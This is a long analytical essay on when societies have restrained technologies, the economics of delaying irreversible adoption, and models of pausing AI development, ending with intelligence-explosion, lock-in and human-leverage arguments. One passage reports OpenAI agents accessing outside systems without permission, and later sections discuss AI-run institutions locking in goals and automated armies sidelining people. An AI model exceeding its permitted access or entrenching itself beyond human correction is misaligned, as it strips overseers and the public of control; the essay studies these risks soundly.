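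When people can gain by breaking the rules, restraint seems to last only if violations can be detected. The early factory acts achieved little until Parliament appointed inspectors, and the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to verify. But detection is not sufficient, since spinning mills spread even though everyone could see them.

Institutions have been most successful at changing the gain from defecting. The Montreal Protocol reduced it through trade restrictions and payments to poorer members. Dafoe's theory needs a qualification here because, although competition may force countries to follow profitable rivals, a treaty can change what is profitable.

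Harm is harder to prove when it is delayed, but governments sometimes act on a prediction, as they did with CFCs. Parents worried about fallout had more political voice than hand spinners, which helps explain why governments acted for the parents but not for the spinners.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six factors. Even if each factor were only present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table contains at most seven. Voice and control might also occur together because rich democracies have both active voters and capable regulators.

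Civil nuclear power and aviation show that good institutions can compensate for limited knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that their worst accidents are too rare and complicated to predict reliably, but that there are relatively few sites or standard designs to supervise. Engineers can add several independent safeguards, and skilled operators can learn from minor failures. The article puts the projected deaths from the Chernobyl disaster at roughly 4,000, less than a third of the 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone.

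That comparison leaves out the land people had to abandon. The article also puts deaths from the Fukushima evacuation at roughly fifty, but Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the disaster's aftermath. Even so, nuclear power has proved much safer than many of its critics expected in the 1970s.

### Technologies left undeveloped

The cases in the table all concern technologies that people developed to some extent. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looked for cases in which somebody could expect large gains from a technology but passed them up because of harm to others or ethical concerns. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last edited in October 2023, lists three cases that AI Impacts had investigated. They include geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight,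 and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to see whether a vaccine works.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | AI Impacts' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protests that grew into national movements, and accidents that served as warnings |
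| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for Covid-19 | Uneven accountability for research ethics boards |

A plausible reading of the last explanation is that people blame a board for a volunteer's death but not for deaths caused by delay.

These cases are further evidence against strong determinism, because the potential gains were enormous. But the estimates are rough, and most of the supposed loss from geoengineering lies in the future. Restraint was also incomplete, since British researchers began infecting volunteers with Covid-19 in 2021, though too late to speed up the first vaccines.

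The researchers found candidates for the list by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and they kept only cases where someone had resisted temptation. The list therefore shows that restraint happens, but not how often. To learn which conditions favour restraint, they would also need cases where people gave in to the same temptation.

None of the three investigated technologies gives a country an obvious military advantage, so they are a weak test of Dafoe's theory. The page lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and land mines as plausible cases, but AI Impacts had not investigated them.

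A larger collection of cases might fill the gap. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising range of strategically promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases, many of which need closer study. Some may simply have been too expensive or unworkable.

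Researchers also disagree about which societies should count as evidence. *No True Scotland* argues for including premodern and little-known ones, because any rule for excluding them is hard to defend. Including them is reasonable for finding out which technologies people can refuse, but evidence from isolated societies is less useful for predicting what a modern state with armed rivals will refuse.

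Believing that a technology is inevitable may discourage people from restraining it, as Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) warns. Many Manhattan Project scientists, for example, joined because they feared a German bomb, but the race was largely imagined, since by 1942 the German army had given up hope of building a bomb in time for the war.

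### Collingridge's remedies

Collingridge doubted that people could predict a technology's effects, so he preferred technologies that were easy to correct. As Genus and Stirling explain, he favoured small units, short construction times, low fixed costs and little dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also wanted societies to keep several options in use so that they never relied on just one.

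Suppose a country expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity. It could build one large station over ten years or twenty small ones that take two years each. If demand stops growing after three years, the country can cancel most of the small stations before work on them begins, whereas the large one would be unfinished and would already have cost a lot. But if the forecast is right, the large station will probably produce cheaper power. Collingridge accepted losing these economies of scale in exchange for flexibility.

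He also warned that high forecasts of electricity demand can be self-fulfilling, a process he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage build too much capacity, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the resulting demand appears to justify the forecast.

Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", in which a few specialists dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe dominated research on lead. Collingridge also wanted critics to have enough money and information to challenge such specialists, and he expected honest experts to disagree.

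The recombinant DNA rules and the Montreal Protocol followed some of Collingridge's advice, since both were easy to revise. But a ban can be harder to enforce when a technology is spread across many small units, as with embryo editing. His advice works better for correcting honest mistakes than for stopping people who mean to break the rules.

Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to identify everyone a technology might affect or how to give weaker groups real influence. He wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto. In 1808 this would have let weavers block pay cuts, but it would also have let mill owners block any law to help weavers. Genus and Stirling also doubt that gradual steps suit problems such as climate change, which call for rapid and widespread action. Small steps can add up to a large change, but they may take too long.

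### Steering and survival

Even successful steering might matter little to whether a civilisation survives. If competition eventually spreads every useful technology, restraint only delays that spread. Societies also recover from shocks. Dafoe notes that the German and Japanese economies returned to their earlier paths within a decade of the Second World War.

Most steering concerns smaller matters than a country's survival. Britain would have survived whether or not Parliament had compensated hand spinners, and a country can function with either keyboard layout. Even when steering only postpones a technology, the delay is worth a great deal to the people who live through it. Japan's neglect of firearms lasted about two centuries, or some eight generations.

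Steering can also prevent damage that competition would have allowed. Paul Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Every producer could have profited while this happened. People might have survived, but with severe damage to their crops and skin.

The objection also misunderstands competition, which favours whatever helps one group against another, whether or not it is good for all of them together. Each superpower built warheads to gain an advantage or avoid a disadvantage, and this increased the danger to both. When there were many separate societies, one could collapse and others could take its place. If a technology made all of them collapse at once, no rival would be left to learn from the mistake.

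## What waiting is worth when a step cannot be undone

When people delay a technology, they lose whatever they would have gained from it in the meantime. The delay can still be worthwhile if they learn something that changes their decision. In 1974, for example, biologists put off some recombinant DNA experiments for seven months and used the time to plan safer ones.

In 1974, economists published two papers on irreversible decisions: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher had in mind natural areas that could not be restored once built on. Both papers showed that people who compare only average gains and losses will take irreversible steps too readily, because they ignore option value. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they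 know more.

### A two-period example

Suppose a country is considering a new technology and cares only about the next two periods. There is a 90 per cent chance that the technology is good and brings a gain of 10 a period, and a 10 per cent chance that it is bad and brings a loss of 60 a period. Without it, the country neither gains nor loses.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × (60 + 60) | 6 |
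| Adopt now, and stop after one period if it is bad | 0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 60 | 12 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth meanwhile | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 3 |

If the country cannot reverse adoption but will learn the truth while it waits, it should wait, because waiting is worth 9 and adopting now is worth 6. Waiting would be worth only 3 if the country learned nothing, so the option value is 9 minus 3, or 6. Someone who overlooked the chance to learn would value waiting at 3 and adopt at once.

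Adopting becomes the better choice if the country would learn nothing by waiting, since adopting is then worth 6 and waiting only 3. It is also the better choice if the country can stop after one bad period, since adopting is then worth 12 and waiting at most 9. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only when people are likely to learn something by waiting.

Waiting can be the better choice even if it might not expose a bad technology. If it would do so with probability *q*, waiting is worth 3 + 6*q*, which is more than the 6 from adopting now when *q* is above one half. If adoption cannot be undone and waiting is certain to expose a bad technology, waiting is better once the chance that the technology is bad exceeds 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent. Yet the technology looks worthwhile on average until that chance reaches 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent, so a country that relied on averages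 would adopt too early if the chance lay between those two figures.

A longer future strengthens the case for a short wait. Over ten periods, adopting irreversibly is worth 30, while waiting one period and learning the truth is worth 81.

### Why adoption should be gradual

A country can also adopt a technology in some parts of its economy before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back.

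Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one numerical example, the initial chance is 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

A sector should switch to a new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much damage would follow. The least dangerous sectors meet this condition first, and others follow as more years pass without a disaster. A translation agency might switch decades before a power grid. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

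The most surprising result is that faster improvement in a new technology can justify slower adoption. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but at 3.8 per cent it should take almost 60.

Faster growth strengthens the case for waiting in two ways. The model assumes that damage is proportional to productivity, so a technology that becomes twice as productive also does twice as much harm in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it.

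Under the paper's formula, the faster technology should start spreading after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one soon has a large advantage over the old technology. The slower technology should be in wider use only from about year 22.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax its use, or ban it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

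The model's two main assumptions do not suit every technology. Damage need not grow with a technology's productivity, and the paper acknowledges that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Years without reported harm are also reassuring only if someone is looking for harm and it would have appeared by then. Leaded petrol raised relatively little alarm for four decades after 1926, largely because its makers paid for most of the research.

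### Learning through use

In this model, people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what happens if they can learn only through use. Laboratory tests can show whether a drug is poisonous, but they may reveal little about how a new social media algorithm will change people's behaviour once millions use it.

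If people can easily withdraw the technology, learning through use is a reason to adopt it sooner. Suppose the technology in the two-period example had a 20 per cent chance of being bad. The country would lose 4 on average in the first period, but it would then know whether to continue and would gain 8 on average in the second, so the early loss would be worth accepting.

When adoption cannot be reversed, a partial trial may be best. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. With the original numbers, adopting it in three-quarters of the economy, and in the rest a period later if no harm appears, is worth about 6.4, compared with 6 for adopting it everywhere at once. If the chance of a bad technology were 15 per cent, a country that could not learn should never adopt it, but one that could learn would gain about 1.5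 from a trial in just under half the economy. The prospect of learning therefore leads optimists to adopt more gradually and pessimists to try a technology they would otherwise reject.

How far this argument applies depends on how quickly harm appears and whether people can repair it. The flash crash of 2010 exposed weaknesses in share trading within minutes, and exchanges could cancel some of the trades. CFCs had been in use for half a century before anyone discovered the ozone hole, and children exposed to lead never recovered what they had lost. When harm is slow and permanent, people who learn by using a technology may find out what they should have avoided only after it is too late to repair the damage.

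### A speed limit that responds to news

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning, with information arriving as a technology is scaled up and also as time passes. In their model, one developer decides how far to scale up the technology and cannot scale it back down. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks than society would be, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

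The proposed solution is a cap on the technology's scale, which the regulator raises over time depending on new evidence. For example, a regulator might allow a company to run 1,000 driverless lorries this year, then raise the limit to 5,000 next year if they have few accidents or keep it at 1,000 if they have many. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes without paying a tax or penalty.

The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its current knowledge. Under the first theorem, no other system of limits and taxes gives a better worst-case result. This holds for every way the developer might learn and every degree of extra appetite for risk that the model allows.

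The cap stops a developer that wants to go faster than the regulator would. A developer that stays below the cap either has had bad news or sees an advantage in waiting for more news. Since the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason that holds it back would also be enough to justify waiting from society's point of view. The regulator therefore does at least as well on average as it would by running the technology itself.

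The second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales. It proves that, among schemes with the strongest form of this guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator will never have reason to replace partway through. If the regulator did have such a reason, a company might scale up quickly in the hope that the regulator would give in.

A rule with a good worst case may not give the best results on average, and a regulator that knew a lot about the developer might do better with a different rule. The theorems also assume that the technology is either good or bad, that the regulator can measure its scale and enforce the cap, and that there is only one developer.

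In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The next month, OpenAI found that its agents had accessed outside systems without permission. An adaptive cap is meant to rise more slowly after news like this.

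### The cost of delay

The loss from waiting depends on what the technology would have provided. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The expected loss of life is then equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the growth gained. If the risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent, and stopping at once would be better. Jones describes these risk figures as "completely made up".

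Even if the risk of extinction is only 1 per cent a year, people should eventually stop, because extra goods matter less to them as they grow richer and staying alive matters more. When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, it is best to continue for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times richer if they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard assumption that makes extra consumption lose value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent.

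In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking if the alternative is never to adopt it. Higher risk aversion means extra consumption loses value faster.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life matters much more than extra wealth, unless risk aversion is very low. Most of the loss from delaying AI may therefore come from medical advances that arrive too late for people now alive.

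Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, so these figures do not show that people should accept a 29 per cent risk today if two years of safety research could cut it to 10 per cent. Growiec and Prettner (2026) put more emphasis on reducing the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that, at realistic levels of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to build the technology at all.

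In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

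That threshold depends heavily on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year, a rate he uses later in the paper, would lower it to about 44 per cent. The threshold also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it does not show that launching now is better than launching later.

His timing models weigh deaths during the wait against progress in safety. In a simplified version, one person in 40 dies each year, and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining AI risk over the same period. The table gives the chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch.

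| Years of delay | Initial AI risk of 20% | Initial AI risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 82% | 35% |
| 3 | 83% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 65% |
| 9 | 78% | 71% |
| 15 | 68% | 67% |

The best delay is about three years for the lower risk and nine for the higher. In Bostrom's own results, most of the best delays are also under ten years. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

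He argues that a short pause would be most useful once developers have a system that can do human-level work but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts a few months to a few years. That estimate depends on his assumption that safety research would suddenly become much more productive, which nobody has been able to test. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

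People's interests differ too. An 85-year-old with heart disease has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy student, who has time to wait for a safer one.

Bostrom's most important omission is future generations, whom he deliberately leaves for later work. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, the best delay in the simplified version rises from three years to about 17, assuming an initial AI risk of 20 per cent and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of extinction from other dangers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring haste, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The models do support some delay in many cases, though, and anyone who cares about later generations should want a longer one.

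### When several developers race

The models discussed so far have one decision-maker, who can wait without anyone else developing the technology first. A rival weakens the case for waiting, because a developer that waits may miss the benefits and still suffer the harm if the rival goes ahead.

Suppose two countries face the irreversible technology from the two-period example. If both adopt it, they share the benefits equally. If only one does, it takes all the benefits in both periods. A bad technology does the same total harm whether one or both adopt it, and the harm falls equally on both. If both wait, they learn whether the technology is good or bad before deciding. The table shows what one country can expect.

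| | Other country waits | Other country adopts |
|---|---|---|
| This country waits | 4.5 | −6 |
| This country adopts | 12 | 3 |

Each country does better by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt and get 3. If both had waited, each would have got 4.5. The information is as valuable as before, but neither country can use it to avoid the harm unless the other waits too.

An agreement could change this. If breaking it carried a penalty of more than 7.5, a country would do better to wait as long as the other did. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way.

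Rival countries do not always rush to adopt a new technology. If any harm would stay within the country that adopts it, each may prefer to let the other try it first. Governments sometimes watch how a new medicine fares abroad before approving it. The incentive to race is strongest when the winner keeps the benefits but everyone shares the harm.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay about when to launch very capable AI, argues that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be reasonable for humanity. So spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk, because a developer might respond by launching sooner.

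A rival also limits how long a cautious leader can wait. Gan models a regulator that promises to enforce a monthly risk cap, like the AI Futures Project's, and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake. The example relies on the group's judgments, including that development at full speed would take 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months in all. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Making it safe enough would take about 17 months, even if all computing power went to safety research.

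If safety research is only half as productive as the example assumes, the necessary 17 months would become 34, which is more than the regulator has, and both promises would be impossible to keep. Nobody has measured this productivity, and the regulator would have to choose its rules before finding out.

If research is productive enough, a company could devote all its computing power to safety at first and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power keeps growing, so a company that started development a year late would need only an eighth of its computing power for it, compared with half if it had started at once. It could use much of the rest for safety.

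Gan calculates that this plan would leave an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it keeps both promises, compared with the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent for full-speed development. Customers would lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13 per cent of the value over five years.

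## Whether the record applies to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion could change many technologies within a few years and affect almost everyone, so the earlier cases may be a poor guide to it, though they would be a better guide to a modest acceleration in AI research. Their relevance therefore depends partly on whether an explosion has already begun.

### Whether an explosion has begun

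By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of AI research, but there was no good evidence that they could keep speeding it up by themselves.

On 18 November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

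The agents contributed far fewer of the ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas much longer.

METR reported on Anthropic the same month, after 11 weeks of interviews and access to confidential research. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that the figure was uncertain. If both figures are right, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR found no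 firm evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned this report shortly before selling shares to the public. Anthropic also removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

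AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the acceleration would become self-sustaining, which means that it would continue even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. (Cunningham works at METR.) In their model this happens when

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

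They put the first term at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each extra point would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

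The actual gain seems to be smaller. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over roughly the period in which Claude gained 16 points. That is 9 per cent for each point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. On these figures, researchers who have made their algorithms 10 per cent more efficient need about 10 per cent more effort to keep up the same pace, but the better AI supplies only about 6 per cent more. Progress would gradually slow if nothing else grew.

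But 9 per cent is an average since February 2025, and the gain from each point has been rising. The latest models could already be close to the threshold. On the other hand, a burst of progress might soon end, because AI is better at improving some parts of a system than others. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, research can at most double its speed. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow researchers down.

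Published experiments do not show an explosion either. Wen (2026) surveyed them in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, can improve how they make further changes. The experiments did not establish that this improvement reliably accelerates. An explosion has therefore probably not begun, but the estimates are too rough to rule out one starting soon.

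### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this once AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers. The table gives their estimates of how quickly research effort would then grow.

| | Growth each year | Growth over ten years |
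|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | About 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century in a decade | Nearly double | About 600 times |
| AI, cautious estimate | 5 times | About 10 million times |
| AI, with self-sustaining improvement | 25 times | About 100 trillion times |

Making progress ten times as fast takes much more than ten times the effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. A rough calculation comes close to their figure of 600. If human research effort grew by 4 per cent a year, it would rise about fiftyfold in a century. Fitting the same work into a tenth of the time would take at least ten times as many researchers, or about 500 times the starting effort. Adding researchers also leads to some duplication, so the real number would be higher.

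MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement from 600 to 10,000 to allow for slow laboratory work, which is still a thousandth of their cautious estimate. The estimate assumes that AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, that efficiency and computing power keep growing, and that countries do not agree to slow down. They think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not if AI reaches this level.

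MacAskill and Moorhouse may underestimate how much laboratory work would slow progress. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials on patients, it would still take six years even if AI did everything else instantly. They reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow medicine. But people depend much more on hospitals and power stations than on theorems, so a century's worth of progress on average might bring them much less than a century's worth of change in the things they use.

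Adoption is also often slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. So even if a century's worth of inventions arrived in ten years, the resulting social change could take longer.

### Why institutions may not keep up

Faster change creates a problem if human thinking does not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade, with people still thinking at their usual speed. The first atomic test would come only about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

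Institutions also have fixed timetables. If technology changed ten times faster, an American president's four-year term would cover 40 years of change at the ordinary pace. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and the same period would cover 130 years of change.

Institutions can act much faster when they have prepared. During the flash crash, CME's computers paused trading within seconds because its staff had already decided what should trigger a pause. This works for dangers that someone has thought of, but it is harder to write a rule in advance for a technology that nobody has invented yet.

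MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than ordinary progress. The eleven earlier cases did not show that faster changes did more harm either, but none of them involved several major technologies arriving at once and competing for the same officials' attention.

### When everyone depends on the change

About 8 per cent of Britain's population spun yarn in 1770, so most people could have helped to support the spinners while their own lives went on as before. An intelligence explosion might disrupt nearly every occupation, along with defence, policing and the news. Few people would be unaffected, and the governments organising help would be struggling with the change themselves.

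The number of people affected could also be an advantage. Hand spinners had no vote and were easy to ignore, but if AI threatened the jobs of lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, their complaints would be much harder to dismiss. This would help only if the threat came early enough for their complaints to matter.

Flint (2021) suggests in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* that the record might not apply to an intelligence explosion, because every powerful institution so far has needed people to run it. A court cannot work without judges and clerks, and even a search engine needs engineers and power station workers. Some machines, such as the rovers on Mars, already operate without people, but they influence events on Earth only through the people who use their data. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that run without people.

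Flint notes that the people inside an institution usually cannot control it; a single clerk, for example, cannot stop a court. But large numbers of people can refuse to cooperate, as weavers around Glasgow did when they stopped 40,000 looms. Rulers have needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service would need far fewer supporters. People under such a ruler would have less power than the weavers had, even if they were much richer.

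### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that persists for a very long time because those who might change it cannot. It would undermine the most hopeful part of the historical record, that later generations often repaired the damage from new technology or gained from it. British wages rose after 1840 and governments phased out CFCs, but in both cases people were still free to change course.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how this freedom could end in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Past regimes changed because their leaders died, successors disagreed about the founders' aims, or officials rebelled. An institution run by AI could avoid all three:

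1. It could store a detailed description of its goals and copy it without error for as long as it liked.
2. It could keep unaltered copies of its original AI systems, and consult them when the goals were unclear.
3. It could have its systems check one another, and replace any whose aims had drifted.

They argue that if such an institution also had no serious rival, it could pursue the same goals, good or bad, for millions of years or longer. A world that had reliably locked in peace would be safer than ours, though its people could not correct mistakes in the original plan.

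This argument is about what is possible and gives little evidence about what is likely. Lock-in would require people to know how to give AI lasting goals, which they cannot yet do reliably. It would also require one institution, or a group acting together, to become strong enough to defeat all opposition. Still, even a small chance of lock-in matters a great deal in deciding how long to wait, because lock-in would leave later generations unable to undo a bad decision.

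### Working horses

Horses are an example of dependents that stopped being useful. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour might become less important, as horses had on farms.

Early machines increased the demand for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways carried goods over long distances, but horses still had to take them to and from the station. Handloom weavers had prospered for a similar reason when machines made yarn cheap.

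Then engines became able to do the horses' own work. American farms had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and only 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88 per cent. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Gregory Clark describes a decline in Britain too, from 3.25 million working horses in 1901 to fewer than 2 million by 1924. He explains that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its food.

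The comparison shows that new technology does not always create enough work for those it displaces. In the past, people found new work because there were many things only they could do. If AI and robots could eventually do all of these things more cheaply, a person's labour might be worth less than the cost of living.

But people differ from horses in ways that could protect them. A horse's owner decided whether it would breed, and often sent it for slaughter when it was no longer useful. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that people, unlike horses, can claim a share of what machines produce because they own property and can vote.

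Owning assets would protect some people much more than others. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures. Someone with shares in AI companies could live well without working, but someone who has only their labour to sell could not.

Votes are spread much more evenly, and people who do no paid work already use them. Pensioners, for example, have great influence in most democracies. But a vote protects people only if those in power accept the result. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that elites extended the vote largely because they feared revolution. A government with automated police would have less reason to fear one. People would therefore enter an intelligence explosion much better placed than horses were, but they could lose some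 of that advantage during it.

### Reasons to expect better outcomes

AI could help people respond to the problems it causes. It could search medical records for an unexpected illness, check whether a country is keeping to a treaty, or summarise 10,000 comments on a proposed law in a few minutes. With AI, researchers in 1930 might have discovered the harm from leaded petrol much sooner by comparing blood tests and school results across a whole country, provided someone had collected the data.

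This help may arrive too late or reach the wrong people. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI might be able to mislead the public before it can reliably correct false claims. Security and purchasing rules often prevent officials who handle sensitive information from using the newest models. Someone also has to act on the advice. In 1925 Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson correctly warned about leaded petrol, but the government let sales resume.

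An intelligence explosion could also create enough wealth to compensate everyone who loses from it. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then raises production to 1,000, but workers' income falls to 10. Workers lose 50 units and owners gain 950. A tax of about 5 per cent on the owners' income would make up the workers' loss.

Having the money to compensate people does not guarantee that it will be done. Parliament could have compensated hand spinners but did not. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing to share the gains before anyone knows who will control them. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything might well prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the gains. Once it has won, it has little reason to accept such a deal or keep one it has already made, so the difficulty is making the agreement binding.

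The danger is also unusually well known. Scientists, company leaders and governments have discussed the risks of AI for years, whereas there were no public hearings on the spinning jenny before Hargreaves built it. The pauses of 2026 show that such warnings can affect what companies do, at least for a few weeks. But a warning that AI will be enormously powerful is also a reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in a coming transformation adds to the pressure to gain an early lead.

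Compensation is probably the strongest of these reasons, because a rich society could pay for it with only a small share of its gains. But compensation depends on people still having enough political power to demand that share.

### Human power and existential risk

Flint also argues from history that rapid gains in human power are dangerous. He says existential risk is much higher today than it was a few thousand years ago because people have become more powerful. AI is likely to increase their power further within years or decades, whether or not they later lose control of the technology. He concludes that AI will probably increase existential risk too, unless people develop it with unusual care. He leaves the risk from AI out of the historical trend to avoid assuming his conclusion.

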